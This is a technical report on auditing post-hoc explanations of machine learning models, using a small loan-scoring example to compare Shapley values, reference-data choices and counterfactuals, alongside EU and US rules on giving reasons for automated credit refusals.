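# Documenting and assessing post-hoc explanations of machine learning models for audit

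## What a post-hoc explanation is and what an auditor has to judge

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine learning model's output that a separate procedure produces after the model has been trained. Banks, hospitals and public bodies attach these explanations to decisions such as refusing a loan or flagging an X-ray. People who had no part in building the model then have to decide how far to rely on the explanation. In this report, the provider is the organisation that runs the model and supplies the explanation, and an auditor is anyone who checks the model or its explanations on someone else's behalf.

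### A model small enough to check by hand

A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to past cases. It takes in facts about a new case, called features, and returns a number, called the score. Turning the score into a decision requires a decision threshold, the cut-off at which the organisation acts one way rather than the other. Moving the threshold can change decisions without changing the model, so explaining a score is different from explaining a decision.

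Take a lender whose model has three features, each either 0 or 1: low income (I), high debt (D) and new customer (N). The model returns a refusal score,

f = 0.10 + 0.20 I + 0.20 D + 0.40 (I × D),

and the lender refuses anyone who scores 0.50 or more. The lender records whether an applicant is a new customer, but N does not appear in the formula and has no effect on the score. The eight possible kinds of applicant therefore reduce to four combinations of income and debt, with three different scores among them.

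| Low income (I) | High debt (D) | Refusal score, new customer or not | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | refuse |

Low income alone adds 0.20 to the starting score of 0.10, and so does high debt alone. Together they add 0.80, because the last term, worth 0.40, counts only when both are present. An applicant with low income, high debt and no history with the lender, written (1,1,1), scores 0.90 and is refused. The formula does not determine how much of the extra 0.40 is due to income and how much to debt, and much of the difficulty with explanations comes from this ambiguity.

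### Why some models need a separate procedure

This formula needs no post-hoc explanation because anyone can read it. The same goes for a short decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in an output. But models quickly become hard to read as they grow. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if any. A regression with hundreds of features is readable only one coefficient at a time. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial supervisors, cites an estimate that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays. It had 6,963,081 parameters, and printing them all would not help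 a doctor see why one image scored high.

For models like that, a separate procedure produces a simpler account of the model. This account has its own assumptions and errors, and it can be wrong even when the model works well.

The distinction between readable models and models explained post hoc is not sharp. Molnar points out that multiplying each feature value in a linear regression by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, which most people class as a post-hoc method. The terms are also used inconsistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it did so, and they note that the US standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round. An auditor who finds either word in a provider's file should look for the provider's definition before relying on the term.

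### One output or the whole population

A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as one applicant's score of 0.90. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole population, for instance how strongly low income raises scores among all of last year's applicants. Developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, while a customer who was refused a loan wants a local one.

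An explanation of one prediction can easily be mistaken for a description of the whole model. Removing low income lowers the score by 0.60 for the applicant who scored 0.90, but by 0.20 for an applicant with low income and modest debt. Both figures are correct, but neither describes how the model treats income in general.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define when an explanation is informative. They start with all the functions the model might be, given what the auditor already knows. They keep those that give the observed output for the case in hand, and then narrow these to the ones that would also yield the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if there is a positive chance that, on a random sample of cases, the narrowed set can produce fewer patterns of decisions than the set that matches the output alone.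 Otherwise, the auditor has learned nothing from the explanation about how the model decides other cases.

Several popular methods fail this test when the model may be arbitrarily complex. SHAP, which gives each feature a share of the score, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but becomes informative when the trees are shallow. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. An auditor who receives a file of local explanations therefore also needs some evidence of how simple or how stable the model is. The loan example avoids this problem because an auditor can run the model on all eight applicants.

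### Queries or internals

Explanation methods also differ in the access they require. Some only query the model. The analyst alters a sample of cases, collects the new outputs and summarises the differences. In permutation feature importance, for example, the analyst shuffles the values in one column among the cases and measures how much the model's errors grow. Shuffling the new-customer column in the loan data would not change any score.

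Other methods use the model's internals, such as a neural network's weights or its gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input. These methods produce many of the heatmaps that show which parts of an image contributed to an output.

Access to the model often determines the choice of explanation method. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that a bank that buys a model may never receive the code, data or methodology behind it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models. An auditor without access to a model's internals can still repeat a query-based explanation if the supplier allows enough queries, but needs the model itself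 to repeat one that depends on gradients.

### Three families of method

**Feature attribution** gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to an output. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, present the output as a sum of these contributions. Molnar warns that attributions are themselves a kind of model on top of the model, so they may be a poor way to justify an output when the stakes are high.

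**Sensitivity analysis** shows how the output would change if an input changed. In the loan table, removing an applicant's high debt lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.30, and the lender approves the loan. A counterfactual explanation is a type of sensitivity analysis that gives the smallest change to the case that would reverse the decision.

**Rule extraction** finds a readable rule that behaves like the model. The rule "Refuse when income is low and debt is high" reproduces every decision in the loan table but doesn't distinguish a score of 0.10 from one of 0.30. Some rules cover only cases close to a given case. An anchor, for instance, is a condition under which most cases get the same decision as the given case.

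The families partly overlap, and Molnar places counterfactuals and anchors somewhere between attribution and sensitivity. For an audit, it matters which question an explanation answers, because a provider can give a sound answer to one question and present it as the answer to another.

### Faithful and plausible

Suppose a hospital group trains a model to find tumours in scans. Most of the scans with tumours come from one cancer centre, whose name appears in the corner of the image, and the model's score comes to depend on that name. A heatmap for a new scan is bright over the name and dark over the tumour. The heatmap correctly shows what the score depends on, and it looks absurd to a radiologist because the model is faulty.

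Faithfulness, which many authors call fidelity, is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how well the explanation matches what a human expert expects. The heatmap over the label is faithful but implausible. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, uses almost the same case, with patient information in the background of the image.

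Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system that an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Heatmaps for this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The hospital was also a strong predictor of pneumonia, which appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone placed a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. The heatmaps show that a model could use the token to identify the hospital, but they don't show how much the pneumonia model used it, because they were made for the network that identified hospitals.

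DeGrave and colleagues closed that gap for COVID-19 models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when an image received the marker more common among positive cases and fell when it received the other marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Evidence of this sort, where changing the suspected cue changes the output, shows that a strange-looking explanation is faithful.

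An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is more dangerous. If the heatmap had been bright over the tumour while the score depended on the label, the radiologist would have approved it. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), argue that this may be the worst case. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations, which will tend to produce convincing reasons with no guarantee that they are the model's. In the loan example, a letter that gave the applicant's being a new customer as the reason for refusal would sound sensible to most loan officers, but it would be false.

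Lago and colleagues recommend evaluating plausibility and faithfulness independently, yet their framework checks plausibility first and expects a method to pass both checks before clinicians assess it. That order saves effort when choosing a display for doctors. It is risky for an audit because, applied strictly, it would discard the heatmap over the hospital label, the one piece of evidence that exposes the model's flaw. An auditor does better to establish faithfulness first and then treat implausibility as a possible finding about the model. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, a paper on biomedical decisions, similarly treats faithfulness as necessary and plausibility as important but dispensable.

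### Who audits

In a bank, model validators and internal auditors do different jobs. The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued guidance in April 2026 to replace their 2011 text. Under this guidance, validators assess whether a model is sound and can use measures of interpretability as part of their evidence. Internal auditors evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, generally without repeating the validators' work. A validator therefore needs the model, the data and the explanation code to rerun an explanation. An internal auditor can often work from records, if they show who tested the explanations and what happened when a test failed. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

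Supervisors examine a firm from outside, with wide powers but limited time. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the international insurance supervisors' association thinks auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than policyholders do. They also describe how the Swiss supervisor FINMA looked more closely where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors or its audit firm, because it wanted to understand what drove the application and how it behaved under different conditions. A list of reasons written for customers would not give a supervisor enough information to understand this.

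Public audit offices examine models that government bodies use, often ones built by outside companies. The UK's National Audit Office wrote a white paper and a catalogue of audit questions with its counterparts in Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany. The office wants auditors to understand the principles of machine learning, common coding languages and the basics of cloud services. Outside assessors may have the necessary skills but lack access, since some can only send cases to the provider and read what comes back.

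### Auditing with explanations and auditing the explanations

An auditor may use explanations to examine a model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyses how much explanations help when the provider keeps the model hidden and answers each query with a decision and an explanation. The auditor wants to know whether one feature, such as a home postcode that may stand in for race, can change a loan decision by itself. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode. If one pair in a hundred gets different decisions, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

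If the model is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, a single counterfactual query can show whether postcode affects its decisions. The counterfactual is the nearest case with the opposite decision, and each of its features differs from the original in proportion to that feature's weight. If the postcode value is the same in both cases, its weight is zero and it never affects a decision.

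The saving depends on the counterfactual being true. Yadav and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the provider answers truthfully, but an auditor in practice can't be sure of that. A provider may have a reason to mislead, and even an honest one can supply a poor explanation by choosing a bad method or stopping the search too early. Auditors therefore need to check the explanations themselves before anyone uses them to approve or reject a model, and what follows is mainly about that check.

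*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes such an audit for models that look for defects in manufactured goods. The audit first specifies the intended use of the explanation, then checks how well the model predicts, and then tests the heatmaps, including by comparing them with random ones. When a claim about the explanation fails these tests, the engineers diagnose the failure before choosing a restricted form of deployment. The intended use has to come first because it determines which tests matter. For example, a heatmap that helps an inspector find a scratch may still be too coarse to establish what the model relied on.

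## What the explanation has to show, and to whom

An audit should begin with a one-sentence statement of the claim that the provider's explanation is meant to support. For the applicant whom the lender refused at 0.90, the same explanation could support at least five claims. Evidence can settle one claim without settling the others, and the claims a provider is legally accountable for vary by jurisdiction.

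### Five claims

The most modest claim an explanation can make is that certain inputs moved this score, and it must say what the score is being compared with. The refused applicant's score is 0.80 higher than that of an applicant with neither low income nor high debt. It is 0.60 higher than that of an applicant with low income but modest debt, and debt accounts for that whole difference. An auditor can check either figure by running the model twice. A provider that says income and debt contributed 0.40 each has also chosen to split equally the 0.40 that arises only when both are present, and no run of the model can confirm or refute that choice.

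A provider may instead claim that a particular change would have altered the decision. For the refused applicant, running the model once more with modest debt confirms that she would have been approved. The claim applies only to the model and threshold in use on the day of the refusal, so the file should give that date. The lender may retrain the model or move the threshold within the next year, so the run doesn't show that it will approve her then, even if she has paid off her debts.

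It is harder to show that a given attribute played no part. In the loan example, eight runs are enough to show that being a new customer has no effect, because they cover all four pairs of applicants who differ only in that respect, and the score is the same within each pair. In a model with hundreds of features, nobody can run every pair, and a zero in one applicant's explanation is evidence about that applicant only. Whether the claim is true can also depend on whether it refers to scores or decisions. For applicants without low income, high debt raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30 but never leads to a refusal, so "debt played no part" is true only of their decisions. An attribute can also affect decisions through inputs that correlate with it. The loan model has no input for age, but if low income and high debt occur together more often among young applicants, the lender will refuse them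 more often. It would then be misleading to say that refusals do not depend on age, even though age is not an input.

Explanations are better at exposing a fault, such as a score that depends on a hospital's label, than at establishing that there is none. Some providers still present them as proof that the model as a whole is sound. But a reader can understand the loan formula completely and still not know whether applicants who score 0.90 fail to repay more often than those who score 0.10.

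The last claim is that the reasons sent to a customer are the true ones. Several steps separate the model from a refusal letter. Software computes an explanation, a rule picks the top items, a table turns them into stock phrases, and a template prints them. The letter can be false even when the explanation is faithful, for instance because the table has no phrase for a combination of income and debt and supplies the nearest one. A letter can also mislead by omission. "Your debt is too high" is correct for the refused applicant, but it leaves out low income, which mattered just as much.

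### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the authoritative reading of that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

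A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, but the information it sent her showed very good credit standing, so the explanation could not account for the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the intervals used to assign those values. The expert thought she should also receive a list of the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

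The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step meets that standard, and a complicated model does not excuse the company from explaining. The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. If the actual profiling differed from the equal weighting the company had described, the company had to explain the difference.

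"Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful to the model. A plausible account that does not match the model fails the standard, even if the customer understands and accepts it. The remark about variations introduces counterfactuals, which state that a change would have altered the decision. For example, a lender could write that with modest debt the score would have been 0.30 and the loan approved. But the Court left it to the national court to decide whether to accept such a statement, so a provider should not assume that one counterfactual will always be enough.

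The customer can do little to check the information she receives. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A provider therefore needs a short account for the customer and a full one that an authority could use to test the short one.

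A company that only supplies scores also cannot leave the explaining to its client. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court ruled in an earlier case, SCHUFA (2023), that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract.

### The AI Act, and whether Article 86 already applies

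The GDPR right does not cover a decision in which a loan officer takes a real part, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can. It gives people harmed by a decision the right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The article covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer", so a bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that the deployer owes the explanation but depends on the developer for the information needed to give it. Article 13 is meant to secure that information by requiring developers to build high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and to supply instructions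 that cover any means the system has of explaining it.

Articles 13 and 86 were both due to apply from 2 August 2026, but they now have different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. This postponed Article 13, which is in Section 2, and the duty to draw up the technical file described in Annex IV. The Omnibus neither amends nor defers Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

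Whether anyone can enforce it yet is less certain. Nearly all of Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is deferred, so a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a system is already in service when Chapter III begins to apply, the Act binds its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts every Annex III system now running. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) However, the Omnibus's recitals justify the delay by citing missing standards and late national authorities, and they describe the exemption in terms of certification and developers' duties. These concerns have little to do with a bank explaining its own refusals.

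A lender would be prudent to act as though Article 86 binds it, since the GDPR already requires much of the same content for fully automated refusals. But it cannot count on receiving Article 13 instructions before December 2027, so its contract with the developer should give it a right to that information.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law regulates the refusal letter directly. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant how to obtain them. *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, without leaving out a principal one. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted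 against the applicant. A US letter could therefore list only income and debt, whereas the European court expects some account of how the data were used.

The commentary does not prescribe a method for choosing reasons. One acceptable method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. This suits a traditional scorecard, in which every factor earns its own points. The loan model does not split the shared 0.40 between income and debt, so the lender needs a rule for dividing it before ranking the two. An auditor should ask for that rule and the reason for it.

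A lender that tells consumers which key factors lowered their credit score must still give them specific reasons for denying their application, according to commentary that the Federal Reserve (2011) added to its own version of the regulation. The score may be only one of the things the lender considered.

The bureau has withdrawn much of what it published about AI and this duty. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) said that lenders using AI or complex credit models may not rely on the reasons listed on the bureau's sample form when those reasons do not accurately and specifically identify their own. An earlier circular, 2022-03, had rejected the complexity of an algorithm as an excuse for vague reasons. The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection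 Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes the 2023 circular in the same batch. The regulation these circulars interpreted is still in force. The NCLC (2025), a US centre for consumer lawyers, advises its readers that they can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation.

The CFPB (2026) has since amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. The amendments concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, and leave the duty to give reasons unchanged. In late 2026 a lender must therefore still give specific and accurate reasons, but has less official advice than before on how to derive them from a complex model.

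The amendment does affect the claim that an attribute played no part. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes how the amendment removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking rule could be unlawful because it fell more heavily on a protected group. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that liability for such effects under other federal statutes and state laws is unchanged. A mortgage lender, which is also subject to the Fair Housing Act, may therefore still need outcomes broken down by group. An explanation that gives a protected attribute zero contribution would not provide them.

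### What bank and insurance supervisors expect

Supervisors mainly want to know whether the model is sound. In the US, they use the Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, as an option that, like comparison with other models, may be more practical than a review of theory when a validator assesses a model's conceptual soundness. Under the guidance, validators should also compare predictions with later outcomes and keep monitoring the model in use, so explanations are one kind of evidence among several.

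Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from this non-binding guidance, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor control of model risk. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. If a bank scores applicants with a conventional model and uses a language model to draft the refusal letters, the guidance covers only the scoring model, even though a false reason is most likely to be introduced during drafting.

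The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and rescinded its own handbook booklet on the subject. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the booklet's 2021 edition for a firmer expectation that, where a model's soundness is hard to evaluate, someone should determine whether its explainability is appropriate to its use. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

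In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation techniques. An explanation may not represent the model's actual decision, may change drastically after a small change in the input, and may not hold for a broader population. There is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, and a misleading one can look plausible. Explanations that misrepresent the decision or are misleading but plausible particularly undermine customer letters. The failure to generalise matters most to a validator who wants to argue from individual cases that the model is sound.

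In its 2025 guidance, which the same paper summarises, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors says an insurer could make its use of a complex system conditional on applying tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognising their limitations. Where the risks are high or the tools fall short, the insurer could consider a simpler model, or use the complex one only to challenge and refine a traditional model. If it cannot achieve the desired level of explainability, it should adopt and document other controls, such as human oversight.

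### Accept the complex model or require a readable one

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that supervisors should sometimes accept less explainability in return for better performance, because a ban on hard-to-explain models could stop banks and insurers from managing risk well and serving clients better. Developers would first have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler challengers in a range of scenarios. Supervisors could then grant a waiver if the complex model performed "unambiguously and significantly better", its explainability gap was limited, and the use was not too risky. The firm would have to accept safeguards in return: frequent stability tests, including by third parties; monitoring of outputs; human oversight; automatic circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme conditions; and, for uses with a large potential impact, readiness to stop using the model quickly.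 For models that set a bank's regulatory capital, supervisors could limit the permitted exposures or impose a stricter floor on the result.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took the opposite position in 2019, arguing that for high-stakes decisions organisations should stop explaining black boxes and use models that people can read directly. Her central argument is that any explanation simpler than the model must be unfaithful to it in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it and nobody would need the original. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful columns such as income and debt. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves note a view from Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models do not always predict better.

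A provider can test the disagreement over accuracy by fitting a short scorecard or a small tree to the same data and reporting how many decisions change and how many more loans go bad. If the difference is small, using the simpler model sacrifices little accuracy. For X-rays and other images, a directly readable model is much harder to build, so Rudin's position is harder to adopt.

Lenders have a further reason to prefer a readable model. The proposed safeguards protect a bank, and to some extent its customers, from bad predictions, but they do not produce true reasons for a refusal. A lender must still comply with Regulation B or the GDPR even if its supervisor tolerates an explainability gap, so a lender that cannot derive accurate reasons from its model is in difficulty however well the model predicts. The readable model is therefore the sensible default for decisions that require individual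 reasons, and the provider should have to show what a complex one adds. Even a perfectly readable model can still rest on bad data, however.

### From claim to evidence

An auditor who has the claim in writing can set the evidence it needs against what providers commonly send in its place.

| Claim | Who mostly relies on it | Evidence it needs | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| These inputs moved this score | Validator, customer | The stated comparison, the rule for dividing joint effects, and reruns in which changing the inputs moves the score as described | A chart that an expert finds sensible |
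| This change would have altered the decision | Customer, court | A rerun of the changed case on the model and threshold in use that day, plus a check that the change is possible | A high attribution for the feature |
| A given attribute played no part | Supervisor, court | Paired cases across the population that differ only in the attribute, a search for stand-ins, and outcomes by group where the law covers effects | The attribute's absence from the inputs, or a zero in one explanation |
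| The model as a whole is sound | Validator, supervisor | Predictions compared with later outcomes, review of data and design, simpler challenger models, and monitoring, with explanations used to look for faults | Any number of convincing local explanations |
| The reasons sent to a customer are the true ones | Customer, supervisor, court | A sample of letters traced back through templates and selection rules to the model's behaviour in each case, including any step a person took | A faithful explanation that nobody has compared with the letter |

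## Feature attribution: how the numbers are made and which choices change them

A claim that some inputs moved a score depends on a comparison case and a rule for dividing joint effects among the inputs. Feature attribution methods supply both, usually through software settings that readers of the chart never see. For the refused loan applicant, one choice of settings makes low income and high debt equally responsible, while another assigns more than nine-tenths of the responsibility to debt, even though the model is the same. Each set of numbers is a correct answer to a different question, and an auditor has to know which question before judging whether the numbers support the provider's claim.

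### Shapley values and the sum rule

The most common rule for dividing joint effects comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to share a group's joint earnings among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to model outputs in 2010, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made it popular under the name SHAP.

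Start with an applicant about whom nothing is known, then reveal her features one at a time and note how far each one moves the expected score. The size of each step depends on what came before it, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average step over all possible orders. Written as a formula, with M features in total, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

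where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in S come before i. The term v(S) is the value function: the score to expect when only the features in S are known.

The values obey a sum rule. Together they equal v(all features) − v(no features), which is the applicant's score minus the starting score.

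In the loan example, suppose zero replaces every unknown feature. Then v is 0.10 with nothing known, 0.30 with only low income known, 0.30 with only high debt known, and 0.90 with both known. Whichever of income and debt comes first adds 0.20, and the other adds 0.60, so each averages 0.40 over all orders. Being a new customer adds nothing in any order. The three contributions total 0.80, which equals 0.90 minus 0.10.

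Shapley proved that his division is the only one that obeys the sum rule, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and adds up properly when two games are combined. The theorem takes the value function as given, but an analyst who explains a model has to build one. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several ways of building it and argues that the uniqueness theorem loses its force because they give very different results. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to trust SHAP charts, though providers sometimes cite it as one. The sum rule is also a weak check, since it can catch an arithmetic error but every Shapley division in this section passes it.

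### What the applicant is compared with

The loan formula cannot run with an input missing, so reference data, which many software packages call the background or baseline, must supply a value. A provider that uses all zeros as reference data compares the applicant with someone who has neither low income nor high debt. The provider could instead compare her with a whole population.

Suppose half of the reference group have low income, half have high debt, and the two are unrelated. The average score in the group is 0.40. Low income and high debt now get 0.25 each, which add up to the difference between 0.90 and 0.40.

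Feature attributions are easiest to understand one reference case at a time. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that when analysts fill in unknown features from a set of reference cases, the resulting attributions are the average of those computed for each case separately.

 The table does this for the refused applicant.

| Reference person (score) | Share of low income | Share of high debt | Total |
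|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (0.10) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Low income only (0.30) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| High debt only (0.30) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Both (0.90) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature is given credit only when the applicant differs from the reference person on that feature. When all four kinds of people are equally common, each column averages 0.25.

If 90% of the reference group instead have low income and 10% have high debt, again unrelated, then people with low income but not high debt make up 81% of the group. Debt accounts for the whole difference from these people, so its average share rises to 0.522, while that of income falls to 0.042. If the two percentages were swapped, income would rank above debt.

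Neither ranking is a mistake. Where almost everyone has low income, high debt sets this applicant apart. But a lender that ranks refusal reasons this way might leave low income out of the letter, even though removing it would lower her score by 0.60, as much as removing her debt would.

No reference group is right for every purpose. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attributions fundamentally. Zero makes sense in the loan example because it means that a problem is absent. It is a poor reference for a model whose inputs are age and income in euros, because it would describe a newborn with no income.

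The intended use should determine the comparison group. The US commentary on refusal letters allows a comparison with people who only just passed. In the loan table, those are the applicants with exactly one of the two problems. If both kinds of applicant are equally common, income and debt each receive an attribution of 0.30.

For refused applicants, Sundararajan and Najmi also suggest giving the reference person the same value as the applicant on anything the applicant cannot change, so that all the credit goes to things she can change. This may help someone who wants advice, but it is dangerous as evidence that an attribute played no part. If the reference person has the same low income as the applicant, the explanation gives income exactly zero, however the model uses it. An auditor who finds a zero should check whether the reference data could have produced any other result.

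Software may also condense the reference data to save time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that one common option groups the rows into clusters and weights each cluster, which changes the population behind the numbers. Replacing the rows with a single average row can matter even more. Suppose half of a reference group have both low income and high debt, and half have neither. Calculated row by row, income and debt get 0.20 each. The average row has half a unit of low income and half a unit of high debt, which matches no one in the group, and it yields 0.25 each. Using the average row would not change the result for a linear model, but the loan model has a joint term.

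### Interventional and conditional value functions

So far, the known features have had no influence on how the unknown ones were filled in. This is the interventional value function (many authors say marginal). It fixes the known features at the applicant's values and draws the rest from the reference data regardless:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

The conditional value function, which some authors call observational, draws the unknown features only from cases that share the applicant's known values:

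v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

If the features are independent, the two are equal. Otherwise they can lead to different explanations.

Suppose that in the lender's data every new customer has low income and no existing customer does. Half of the applicants have low income, and half have high debt, which is unrelated to income or customer status. The interventional version attributes 0.25 each to income and debt, and 0 to new-customer status because the formula does not contain that variable.

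Under the conditional version, knowing that someone is a new customer also tells us that she has low income, so it raises the expected score from 0.40 to 0.60. In any order, whichever of these two features comes first changes the expected score, and the other adds nothing. Income comes before new customer in three of the six possible orders, where it adds 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. Dividing the sum by six gives income a share of 0.117. New customer gets the same share, even though the model does not use it, and debt gets 0.267.

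The conditional result also depends on which columns the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out the new-customer column, the attribution for income goes back to 0.25, even though the model has not changed.

### Which version is right

The dispute began because SHAP values were not computed the way they were defined. Lundberg and Lee defined them with conditional expectations, which are hard to compute, so they used an approximation that assumes the features are independent. This approximation is the interventional version.

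Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treated the approximation as a defect to correct. Features in real data are rarely independent, and Aas et al. warned that ignoring this may give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. One reason is that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of values absent from its training data, so its outputs there may mean little.

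Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, concluded the opposite, that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the computer. The entered numbers cause the output, whatever causes low income in the world. To find out what one of these numbers does, an analyst should therefore set it by hand and leave the others as they would naturally occur. The paper gives the example of a model that copies its first input and ignores its second. When the two inputs are always equal, and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the conditional version gives the ignored input half of the credit.

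Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model of diabetes progression fitted to data on 442 patients. The model used three of ten features, but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. They also showed that the conditional version is fragile when the analyst computes it from exact matches in the data. If all of a patient's values are unique, revealing any one feature identifies the patient, so all features get equal credit whatever the model does.

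Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that which version to use depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by each version, and set the top features to their average values one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a logistic regression a feature's interventional value is by definition the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average.

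In their other test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a sparse linear model, and checked how many of the 40 each ranking recovered. The conditional ranking recovered more because it spread credit among correlated genes, including some that the model did not use. That is useful to a biologist looking for causes of the response, but not to an applicant who asks why a particular model refused her.

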